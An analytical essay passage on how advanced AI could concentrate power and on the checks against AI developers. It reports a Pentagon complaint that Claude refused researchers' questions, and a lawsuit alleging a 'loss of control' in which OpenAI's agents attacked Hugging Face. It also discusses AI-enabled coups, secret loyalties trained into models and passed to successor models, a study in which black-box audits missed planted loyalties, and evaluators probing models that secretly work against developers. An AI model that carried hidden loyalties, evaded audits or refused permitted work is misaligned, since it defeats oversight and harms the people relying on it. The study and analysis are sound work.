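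Nvidia would have a commercial reason to keep that channel open. Anyone who downloads a model needs chips to run it, and many small users would make Nvidia less dependent on a few huge customers that are designing replacements for its products. Nvidia would have less reason to help those models run well on Google's chips. If it started to favour its own chips, developers could publish elsewhere, and people would keep the models they had already downloaded. New users might still choose whichever models and chips the website made easiest to use.

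## The need for many people's cooperation

A company that owned every AI chip would still need technicians to run its data centres, and a government that wanted to take over the company would need police to enforce the takeover. Rulers and owners depend on soldiers, officials, workers and taxpayers, who can refuse an order, leak a plan, strike or leave. Their refusal can stop a ruler who has already defeated the courts and the legislature. Advanced AI could weaken this check by doing the work of the people who might refuse.

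### Refusal in Berlin and Myanmar

In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist politician, as head of government. The elected ministers fled. A general strike stopped the trains and cut off gas and electricity in the city. Many senior civil servants refused to work for Kapp, and the central bank refused to give him money. He gave up after four days.

The ministers had fled because the army's commanders refused to fire on the rebels. Refusal can therefore help a coup as well as stop one, and it protects people only if those in key positions want to protect them.

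Myanmar's army overthrew the elected government in February 2021. Doctors, teachers, railway workers and bank staff went on strike, and many hospitals and banks closed. But most soldiers kept obeying the generals, and soldiers killed hundreds of protesters in the first months. The regime also earned foreign currency from natural gas exports, which the strikers couldn't easily stop. Armed groups later took over much of the countryside, but the generals stayed in power.

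A strike by people a ruler can do without mostly hurts the strikers and the public. Kapp needed the strikers and civil servants almost at once, but Myanmar's generals could survive for years without teachers.

Some coups need very few people. Rose Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration* (2025), an article for the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, lists coups by 150 soldiers in Gabon, 60 in Dahomey (now Benin) and only 10 in Ghana. Other troops may stand aside because they fear bloodshed, don't know what is happening or think the plotters have popular support. A soldier who resists alone may be shot, and resisting is much safer alongside thousands of others, so the plotters can succeed by convincing each soldier that the others won't resist. They still need officials and taxpayers to cooperate afterwards, but by then refusing is more dangerous.

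### How many people have to agree

Unlike a strike, a leak needs only one person. Suppose each person in a plot independently has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody talks is 0.99 raised to the power of the number of participants. The table compares this with a plot carried out by copies of one AI model, assuming that every copy behaves the same way and that there is a 1 per cent chance the model is disposed to report the plot.

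| Participants | Chance of exposure, independent people | Chance of exposure, copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 1% |

Real people don't decide independently. Plotters recruit friends, and frightened people copy those around them, so the true figures for people would be lower. Copies of a model may also behave differently when given different instructions. But a plotter can delete a conversation in which the model refused and try again with different wording, whereas a soldier who refuses remembers the order and can tell someone about it.

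The uniformity of AI copies could also work against a plotter. A general who needs a thousand willing soldiers can search an army of 100,000 for them, but if an AI model reliably refuses, trying more copies won't help. A few people's decisions about how to train the model would then matter as much as the consciences of a thousand soldiers.

### AI in place of people

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million. Hadshar uses these figures to show how many people a large undertaking now has to persuade that its work is good, or at least acceptable. With AI workforces, a small group could do the same work without persuading anyone.

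The comparison somewhat overstates how much the need for cooperation checks power today. Most of the Manhattan Project's workers did not know they were helping to build a bomb, so they had no chance to object. A project can need many people's labour without needing their informed consent. Still, large projects are hard to keep secret, and some of the people who understand them may talk.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar adds that it is hard to turn money into human labour. A billionaire has to find people who have the right skills and are willing to do the job. With AI, the billionaire could run more copies instead, as long as there was enough computing power. People with more money could therefore gain far more from AI than everyone else, even if everyone could use it.

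*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Hadshar wrote with Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden, considers how such a workforce might help someone seize a government. In the simplest case, a head of state might openly insist that military and government AI systems obey him or her personally instead of the law. If these systems had replaced most officials and soldiers, the head of state could cancel an election and few people would be in a position to object. Leaks would also become rarer unless the AI systems had some way to report wrongdoing.

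Open loyalty is easy to notice, so legislators and generals could oppose it before the systems came into use. But they might give way if they feared losing a war to a country that automated its army faster. Hadshar cites forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus, who gave a 30 per cent chance that by 2030 a G20 country would field a lethal weapon system that acts without human approval. One such system would be far less capable than an army that could hold a capital city.

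A secret loyalty is harder to notice. It is a hidden disposition, trained into an AI system, to serve a particular person or group, and the system would behave normally in most situations. A company's chief executive might train one into a model that helps to train the company's next model, which could then inherit the loyalty. If the government later bought the company's systems for its army, the executive would have hidden influence over the soldiers. A foreign government or a faction within the country's own government might try the same thing.

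The danger is greater if one developer is far ahead, because nobody else would have AI good enough to examine its models. A large lead, which automated research might lengthen, would also give a few people exclusive access to the best systems. They could use these systems to plan, persuade opponents or break into the other side's military computers.

Replacing an army requires reliable robots as well as capable software. Stopping other people from resisting might require much less progress, since ten soldiers have done it without AI. Long before machines could replace an army, an AI system could make a small coup more likely to succeed by spreading false reports and tailoring its arguments to each undecided colonel.

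Hadshar notes that coups almost never happen in mature democracies. This record is a good reason to expect few coups while they depend on human soldiers and officials, but a weaker reason once they no longer do. Fear of the AI itself may also deter plotters, because a system that doesn't reliably follow its users' goals could act against them.

### Governments that no longer depend on citizens

People could also lose this leverage without a coup. In his essay *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago points out that powerful actors invest in people who make them money. Companies offer parental leave to attract good employees, and states build schools because educated citizens produce more.

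Suppose a government spends $1 on schooling and the pupils eventually earn $4 more, in today's money. With a tax rate of 30 per cent, the government gets back $1.20, so even a ruler who cares only about revenue will fund the schooling. If competition from AI reduces the extra earnings to $2, the government gets back only 60 cents. The extra earnings are still twice the cost of the schooling, but that ruler no longer has a reason to fund it.

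Drago and Rudolf Laine later expanded the argument in *The Intelligence Curse*. They expect companies to first stop hiring for junior jobs and then lay off people at increasingly senior levels. Wealth and power might then stay with whoever already had them, because other people could no longer gain them by doing valuable work.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to culture as well as to the economy and the state. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting or boycotting, but also without trying, because the systems cannot run without them. In the United States, workers have received about 60 per cent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. If AI took over most work, households would have less to spend unless they had another source of income. Businesses would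 then have less reason to make what people want.

States depend on their citizens for more than taxes. A government can't mistreat people too badly if its soldiers come from the same families, and police officers and clerks can use discretion in applying a harsh law. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states competing for military and economic strength will be tempted to replace these people with AI. AI officials would work all day and would not take bribes or build a following of their own. But the qualities that make them honest would also leave them less able to resist a bad ruler.

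A loss in one area could cause losses in others. For example, a company that has grown rich by replacing workers can lobby against a tax meant to support those workers.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people may become much richer through benefits or shares while losing their influence over where the economy goes. In the absolute case, they struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI businesses outbid them for land and energy. Only absolute disempowerment would show up quickly in measures of living standards, so a society could give up much of its influence during an apparent boom.

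### States that live on oil

A rentier state lives mainly on income such as oil revenue rather than taxes on its citizens' work. Writers on AI use it as a partial preview of how advanced AI could affect states. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2017), oil is the easiest industry to tax. It also requires large upfront investment, which encourages state ownership. A ruler with such an income can pay the army and buy the loyalty of powerful families without asking the public for much.

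But oil does not have the same effect everywhere. Drago lists Norway as a rentier state, alongside Saudi Arabia, Venezuela and Oman, yet it is a democracy with good schools and hospitals. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, note that the United States and Canada became major economic powers partly through resource revenue and remained democratic. They add that oil arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela. They suggest that the political damage may occur only in particular places or periods, such as after the oil price rise of the 1970s.

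Some of the apparent damage may also run the other way. Bad government can prevent other industries from growing, which leaves oil as a large share of what remains. (Economists use "resource curse" for a different claim too, that oil and gas production crowds out manufacturing. Frankel (2026), in *Is the US Falling Victim to the Resource Curse?*, says that experience in the United States, Australia, Chile and Norway does not support that claim, but this leaves open what oil does to democracy.)

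Norway had elections, strong unions and an honest civil service before it found oil. Its experience fits Acemoglu and Robinson's model, in which the outcome depends on how strong society is at the start. Under that model, a country whose citizens already control their government might receive large AI revenues without its citizens losing that control, while citizens of a dictatorship would have much less chance of gaining it.

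But Norway is only a partial test, because its government still collects ordinary taxes, and Norwegians still do the country's work and serve in its army. Oil gives a government another source of money, but the government still needs teachers, police officers and engineers. Even with oil money, an extra dollar spent on the school in the earlier example would still bring in $1.20. AI could directly reduce that return and also replace the police.

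In another respect, AI revenue might be safer than oil revenue, because an AI developer has to keep spending to stay ahead of its rivals, while an oil field stays valuable without much invention. If many companies in different countries sold similar systems, prices would fall, and much of the benefit would go to their customers rather than to one government. No existing state depends on AI for most of its income and work, so the evidence from oil can suggest what to look for, but not how likely AI is to have the same effect.

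### Reasons to doubt the loss of leverage

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled for ten years after AI had replaced half of all office work, people would have time to change tax laws and train for other jobs, and the remaining work would still give them leverage. The disempowerment argument allows for uneven progress, but it does require AI to keep replacing people faster than institutions adapt.

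Human work may also keep its value. Past automation moved people into other jobs, and if AI did nine-tenths of the work of building a house, the people who did the last tenth could become very valuable. Hadshar accepts that this could happen but thinks it might be temporary. She cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and the same chance that every occupation would be fully automated by 2116. The two questions are so similar that the 69-year gap between the answers is a reason not to put much trust in either date.

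Even if some people's work stays valuable, that may not protect everyone. A thousand engineers who maintain the power grid could stop a dictator by striking, but they might accept high salaries to keep working, which would leave everyone else without leverage.

Being needed has not always protected people. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Hadshar says that nobody can take away a person's labour, though she adds that people can be locked up. Slave owners took other people's labour by force for centuries, and its great value gave them a reason to continue. Work gives people leverage only if they can safely withhold it, which usually depends on laws and allies.

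Votes and laws can also protect people who don't work. Pensioners do little paid work, yet democratic governments spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. If AI made a country much richer, voters could demand a share of the money through taxes or public ownership. Most powerful people would also have reason to defend the existing system, since they could lose out if one small group took control.

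This reply is strong while elections still decide who governs. Hadshar describes a country where elections continue but lose most of their effect. Biased AI systems there help parties choose candidates who suit the technology companies, voters who depend on state benefits pick whoever promises the most, and a few people decide foreign policy and investment. Pensioners today live among working relatives, and human officials count their votes and pay their pensions. A whole population living on state payments would be more vulnerable than they are, though not necessarily powerless.

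AI could also make citizens stronger. It could help them read budgets, compare their views and notice when a minister is lying. Hadshar mentions that it could also allow more direct democracy. Good advice is especially useful for resisting a coup, because people often stand aside when they are unsure what is happening. But if almost everyone relied on AI advisers from two companies, those companies could slant the advice or accidentally train the models to favour their interests. To benefit, citizens need advisers outside the control of the people they are trying to check.

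### Models that refuse to help

If AI replaces people who might refuse, one response is to make AI refuse in their place. Developers write documents describing how their models should behave, and Hadshar proposes testing these documents to make sure models trained on them won't help with power grabs. An AI soldier would then refuse to surround parliament, and an AI programmer would refuse to write code for a secret loyalty.

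Recognising an illegitimate seizure of power is the hard part. Plotters could have one copy of a model draw a map of the city, another arrange trucks and a third write a radio announcement, without revealing the purpose to any of them. An overly cautious model could also do harm. The German ministers of 1920 needed soldiers willing to use force against the rebels. Machines trained to stay out of every political conflict would have left them as defenceless as the army did.

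The developer could remove this safeguard by retraining the model, which might require only a small team. A government could order the developer to do so, or take the model and have its own staff retrain it. Anyone who stole the model could also try to retrain it, and they wouldn't need to steal an open-weight model. A human army is harder to change in this way, since nobody can quickly alter the consciences of 100,000 soldiers.

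### AI that follows the law

Another proposal, from *The Law-Following AI Framework* (O'Keefe et al., 2025), is that AI agents should refuse illegal actions even when those actions would benefit the people they work for. It draws on the law governing human employees and other agents, who remain responsible for their own crimes so that an employer can't profit from crimes by telling someone else to commit them. Employers could get around this rule by using AI agents that had no duty to obey the law.

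Courts and legislatures have at least tried to define what is lawful, which gives a model more guidance than an instruction to avoid illegitimate power. But *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that laws written for people may not cover actions that become harmful only at an AI system's speed or scale. For instance, large numbers of trading agents might learn to get around rules against market manipulation. Many laws also depend on a person's intent, and it isn't clear how to apply that concept to a machine.

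Whoever controls the law could remove much of this protection without changing the models. In March 1933, the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which allowed Hitler's cabinet to make laws without parliament. An AI official that obeyed the statutes in force would then have obeyed the cabinet. A more sceptical one might have asked whether the vote was valid, since the government had arrested opposition deputies and stormtroopers had intimidated others. Such scepticism would have been useful in 1933, but many people would be uneasy about letting AI decide which laws count. A law-following system is therefore better at stopping a ruler who breaks the constitution than a ruler who already controls the bodies that interpret it.

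### Audits for secret loyalties

Neither kind of refusal helps if someone has secretly trained the model to make an exception for him. Auditors would have to find the hidden loyalty before an army or ministry started using the model. Hadshar gives some reasons to think they could. Auditors can test a model in far more situations than they could arrange for a human spy, look at its internal workings and search its training data. But they may not get enough access, or may lack AI good enough to examine a much more advanced model.

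A recent experiment supports giving auditors access to the training data. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) planted loyalties in models and found that questioning the models from outside rarely exposed them, even when the auditors knew whom the loyalty favoured. Checking the training data worked better. The models were small and the loyalty was narrow, so results could differ for larger models or broader loyalties.

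The developer usually controls the data and could withhold it or hand over a cleaned copy. A government that benefited from a secret loyalty could declare the model a military secret and dismiss the auditors. Staff who worked on the training might still expose the deception, but there would be fewer of them as a company automated its research.

### Keeping people necessary

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine argue for preserving the original check, the need for many people's cooperation, for as long as possible. They recommend tools that help people work instead of replacing them, such as models that a small business can adapt to its local knowledge. They also want to use technology to reduce the risk of AI-assisted disasters, because a disaster could persuade voters to hand emergency control of AI to a few people. One example is screening orders for synthetic DNA so that fewer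 dangerous pathogens can be made.

They don't expect people to remain economically competitive forever, but they hope more people will own and control parts of the AI economy by the time their labour loses its value. They estimated that AI was almost nine years away from doing year-long tasks with 80 per cent reliability, extrapolating from the research organisation METR's measurements of the length of software tasks that AI could complete. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR later reported faster progress, which would shorten that estimate if it continued.

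This safeguard can disappear without anyone plotting to remove it. An employer who can replace ten workers with a cheaper AI system has a reason to do so, even if every employer would prefer a society where people still had leverage. Governments could slow the change with taxes or subsidies, but a government that wanted to depend less on its citizens would have no reason to, and one that feared a faster-moving rival might decide that slowing down was too risky.

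## Governments, auditors, courts and staff as checks on AI developers

If AI makes people's work less necessary, more will depend on the institutions that can check AI developers directly. Regulators, auditors and courts do this from outside a company, and its board and staff do it from inside.

### Four tests for a check

An effective overseer can see what an institution is doing, understands it, does not depend on the institution and can penalise it. A restaurant inspector meets all four conditions if she can enter the kitchen unannounced, recognises spoiled meat, is paid by the city and can close the restaurant. If she has to book her visit, the owner will probably clean the kitchen first, and if the owner pays her, she has a reason to overlook spoiled meat.

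Failing one test can make a check useless, so several moderate weaknesses can make it unreliable. Suppose a regulator has an 80 per cent chance of passing each of the four tests, independently of the others. It then has only a 41 per cent chance of passing all four. Adding an equally good, independent regulator would raise the chance that at least one works to 65 per cent. The gain would be smaller if both relied on the same reports from the company.

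Institutions can also pass the tests together. An auditor who can't fine anyone is still useful if a court acts on what she finds.

### AI as a fourth power

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that the existing checks need redesigning because some AI systems have become a separate power alongside the state, enterprises and people. The title refers to the proverbial 800-pound gorilla, which is so powerful that it can do as it likes and others have to adjust.

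They count a system as an actor if others have to plan around it, treat its outputs as decisions and cannot easily bypass or override it. They don't claim that these systems are conscious or should be legal persons. Corporations became actors in much the same way, because people were already bargaining with and suing them. A market doesn't qualify because it has no identifiable decision-maker to hold responsible.

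In this scheme, states, companies, people and AI systems can each check the other three. States can ban an AI system, companies control its training data, and people can refuse to use it. AI can in turn change faster than regulators can respond, take over decisions from companies and influence what people believe.

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues propose a mix of central and local checks, many of which would help with one of the four tests. Oversight bodies that could subpoena documents would get more information. Publicly owned AI would help governments and citizens understand the technology without depending on the companies that sell it. Local communities could penalize a developer by vetoing its AI system in their area.

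Another proposal is that an AI system's authority to make decisions should expire unless someone renews it. Deadlock would then end that authority, so a company that wanted to keep a harmful system running could no longer do so by capturing only one body.

It is less clear that AI is already a separate power. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues give the example of the algorithm that the British government used in 2020 to grade pupils whose exams it had cancelled. The algorithm marked down pupils from disadvantaged schools, and after a public outcry the government dropped it within days. Their point is that a failed algorithm can damage the institution that relied on it. But the algorithm doesn't meet their own definition of an actor, because the government could discard it so quickly.

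For now, the company that trains a model can usually retrain it or switch it off, so checking the AI mostly means checking the company. Calling the AI an actor might help a company blame its model for harm. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't settle who is liable, and they warn of "governance theater", in which committees multiply and decisions stall. The framework would fit better if institutions came to rely on AI systems so heavily that nobody could remove them.

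### Regulators and courts

The table applies the four tests to public bodies and to the auditors that Illinois will require.

| Check | Sees | Understands | Independent of developers | Can impose a cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Can demand documents and access to models | Can appoint outside experts | Yes | Fines, and orders to withdraw a model |
| Auditors under Illinois's SB 315 | From 2028 | Depends on the auditor | Depends on who chooses and pays them | Mainly through others who act on the audit |
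| US Federal Trade Commission | Can demand documents | Mostly lawyers and economists | Yes, but less so from the president | Settlements and court orders |
| State attorneys general | Can demand documents in a lawsuit | Rely on expert witnesses | Yes | Penalties and court orders |

The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. As of December 2026, these powers are too new to have much of a record.

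Even a large fine may not deter a company. A developer with revenue of $60 billion a year would risk a fine of up to $1.8 billion. If the chance of being fined were one in four, the expected cost would be at most $450 million. A company that could earn an extra $1 billion by skipping three months of testing would still profit. An order to withdraw the model is a stronger threat. If Europe provided a fifth of the company's revenue, a one-in-four chance of losing that market for a year would mean an expected loss of $3 billion in revenue. But the European Commission has little influence over a model that an American company uses only internally.

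Illinois's audits begin in 2028, and developers will have replaced their current models several times by then. How much the audits achieve may depend on who picks the auditors. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the firms that audited their pollution. The economists Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran an experiment that instead assigned auditors to some factories at random. A central fund paid these auditors, who knew that their readings might be rechecked. They reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. But pollution is easier to measure than the safety of an AI model, so AI audits would be harder to recheck.

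In September 2026 an official of the Federal Trade Commission confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The agency can demand internal documents, but an investigation may end without any action. The agency has also become less independent of the White House, because President Trump dismissed two of its commissioners in 2025.

California sued OpenAI in November. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the July attack by OpenAI's agents on the model-sharing company Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. He also accuses the company of putting growth ahead of safety. No court has tested these claims yet, but the lawsuit could give the state's lawyers access to documents that OpenAI would not otherwise publish.

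Competition law has been slow. The US government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released. A judge found in August 2024 that Google had broken the law, but a year later he declined to make it sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search. American competition law also doesn't prohibit having a monopoly, only abusing one, so a developer that pulled far ahead through better research might never break it. Competition law can also discourage caution, because rivals who agree to slow down together may look like a cartel.

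### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary and carries no legal penalty. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

Earlier that month, Anthropic had made a more specific promise, to give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would do the same.

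Outside evaluators used to mostly test finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for putting evaluators inside companies because a company may use a model internally long before then, and some of the worst dangers could arise during that time. The risk also depends on how the company monitors its models, which a test of the model alone can't show. Apollo Research, which looks for signs that AI models deceive their developers, has an interest in this argument because it does such work itself.

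On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving employee-like access to METR, a non-profit that will publish its assessments of the company's risks. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. The company says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. METR seems to meet that standard better than Accenture, which has a business partnership with Anthropic to help companies adopt Claude.

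OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, whose tasks are quite narrow.

| Assessor | What it examines | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Two separate assessments |
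| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own tests of its models' alignment | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | Models during training, partly to help fix faults | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

These evaluators probably pass the test of understanding better than any regulator, but their access is weaker. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that evaluators could ask to speak to other employees and that it expected the relationships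 to deepen.

OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not just because it is embarrassing, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Apollo can publish its own conclusions, but OpenAI can limit disclosure of the evidence.

A clean report is weaker evidence that a model is sound when the evaluators had only narrow access. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a model has a serious hidden fault, and that evaluators with full access would find such a fault 90 per cent of the time. If they find nothing, the chance of a fault falls to about 2 per cent. If evaluators with narrow access would find it only 30 per cent of the time, a clean report from them lowers the chance only to about 15 per cent. Under the terms Apollo Research negotiated,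 its team may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026), so readers can judge how much weight to give a clean report.

Evaluators put pressure on developers mainly through publicity. But they depend on developers for access, so an evaluator that publishes harsh reports may worry about not being invited back. Mandatory assessments would help, especially if the developer couldn't choose the assessor.

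Commentators disagree about how much credit OpenAI deserves. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of organisations and says that nobody forced the company to admit them, but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's promise of employee-level access. According to ITPro, political pressure did force OpenAI to act. The company itself linked the programme to the Accord, which suggests that even an unenforceable pledge can have some effect. But Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that much safety testing still took place within the companies in November.

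### Boards and employees

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board of the non-profit that controlled the company had the legal power to remove him, but it was poorly informed. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later said the board had learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter.

More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Many also stood to make money from a planned share sale that the crisis put at risk. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board. Refusal to cooperate had helped to stop Kapp's coup, but at OpenAI the staff's refusal defeated the board, which was supposed to check the chief executive.

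Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, after a law firm's review concluded that his conduct had not required his removal. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the non-profit kept the right to appoint the company's directors and received about 26 per cent of its shares, while Microsoft held about 27 per cent. A safety committee can stop the release of a model. These powers provide a formal check on management, but the non-profit now has a large financial stake in the company's success, and at the time of the reorganisation mostly the same people sat on both boards. Nobody knows whether the directors could dismiss a popular chief executive today.

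Anthropic tried to solve the problem differently, by giving the right to elect a majority of its directors to a trust whose members own no shares. A large enough majority of shareholders could change that arrangement. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, so its directors now answer to public investors as well.

Employees know more than any outsider, which is why OpenAI's list of approved contacts matters. But they depend on the company for their salaries, and speaking out can cost them a lot in shares. In 2024 reporters revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then released them from those agreements. Since January 2026 a California law has protected some employees who report catastrophic risks at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models.

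Staff can also stop a project by protesting openly. In 2018 thousands of Google employees objected to Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone footage, and Google let the contract expire. In 2025 Google dropped its public promise not to build AI for weapons. Without a law or contract to enforce it, a concession to employees lasts only while management finds it useful or employees keep up the pressure.

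### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, days after Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5, the US government ordered the company to block all foreign nationals from using it. The order also covered Claude Mythos 5, a less restricted version, and applied to foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. In a statement quoted in Mint's *Anthropic ‘abruptly’ disables Fable 5, Mythos 5*, it said that it had to do so to be sure of complying.

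The Commerce Department issued the order under its power to control exports. A US official confirmed this, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, which describes the order as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Anthropic said it had received no detailed written explanation, but believed the government was worried that someone had found a way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for cyber attacks. According to *US Govt Orders Anthropic To Suspend Foreign Access*, Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration and found that it exposed only a few minor, previously known software flaws, which Anthropic said other public models could also find.

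The Commerce Department lifted the controls about two and a half weeks later, and customers began to regain access on 1 July, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

The order was a check independent of Anthropic, and it placed a heavy burden on the company within hours. If the danger had been serious, that speed would have been very valuable. If Anthropic's account is right, officials misjudged a minor problem, but the public has heard mostly Anthropic's side. Zafar (2026) notes in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that the government never explained itself, and that the restrictions came after another department had labelled Anthropic a security risk. The timing doesn't prove a connection, but when officials give no reasons, outsiders can't tell a safety measure from a punishment. Requiring officials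 to publish their reasons within a week, with secret details removed, would preserve most of the speed and give courts something to review.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

That other dispute was about who decides what a model may do. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the US defence department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The department, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic wanted assurances that the department would not use it for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance.

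After the talks failed, the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March 2026. It used two laws to bar the company's products from department contracts. Anthropic challenged both designations, with mixed results.

| | California district court | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law behind the designation | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
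| Whose conduct the law covers | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Outcome | Unlawful, with a permanent injunction | Lawful, by two votes to one |
| Was it retaliation for Anthropic's public statements? | Yes | No, it followed from a refused contract term |

Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the appeals court distinguished the California ruling instead of rejecting it, because the two laws define the risk differently. In the California ruling, Judge Rita Lin had found that the department wanted to make a public example of Anthropic.

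The department had a serious argument. It feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during a military operation, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). It had evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Another point in the department's favor is that voters can remove a government but have no say over Anthropic's terms of use.

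The appeals court, however, deferred heavily to the government. It asked only whether the department's decision was reasonable, and resolved unclear points in the government's favour because national security was at stake. It also treated the department's failure to follow required procedures as harmless. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after delivery, and that the company had already fixed the refusals. The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent. Even an independent court can be a weak check if it defers to the government on the facts.

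In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse thought a rehearing likely because the full court had overturned similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The designation, which the appeals court had upheld, was still in force in late November.

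Anthropic was also acting as a check on the state. It understands its model, and it could afford to refuse because $200 million is little to a company that went public at almost $2 trillion. But a supplier can see little of what an army does with software on classified systems. According to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which cites CNBC, the military used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed.

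How much Anthropic can hinder a government by refusing to help it depends on whether its rivals also refuse. If one of four suppliers refuses to help with surveillance, the government can buy from the other three. Like Galbraith's large retailers, it can play its suppliers off against one another. Competition between developers usually protects customers, but here it also makes it harder for any one developer to restrain the state.

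### When business and government merge

Buterin warns that business and government may merge their interests instead of checking each other. The two have moved closer in the United States. In 2025 the government took a stake of about 10 per cent in the chip maker Intel. The army made executives from OpenAI, Meta and Palantir officers in its reserve. The Pentagon offered contracts of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

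A company as large as Anthropic can also gain political protection through its share price. On 20 November, the day after its shares began trading, a senior Pentagon official said on television that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply-chain risk. The shares were already falling. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, complained about the timing and said the administration should coordinate its messages better. This is only an anecdote, but the pressure on officials to avoid hurting share prices will grow if more voters keep their savings in AI companies.

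The conflicts of 2026 are evidence against a complete merger between government and AI developers. The federal government shut off one of Anthropic's best models and barred the company from defence contracts, and Anthropic sued. The disputes also show that different parts of government act independently. Judges overruled one of the Pentagon's designations, and California took OpenAI to court even though the company's chief executive had just signed a pledge with the president.

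But a conflict can also push companies toward the state, because other developers have now seen what happened to the one that refused. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* says the ruling could turn a law associated with hostile suppliers into a tool against American companies whose restrictions conflict with the government's needs. A developer that gives in to avoid that risk will still look independent, because it will have its own shareholders and perhaps a fierce rivalry with other developers, but it will no longer refuse the government's requests.

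If federal officials and the leading developers came to want the same things, the checks most likely to survive would be those that neither controls, such as state governments, courts and foreign regulators. These can come under pressure too. An American president cannot dismiss the European Commission, but in August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules hurt American technology companies.

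## Spreading access to AI

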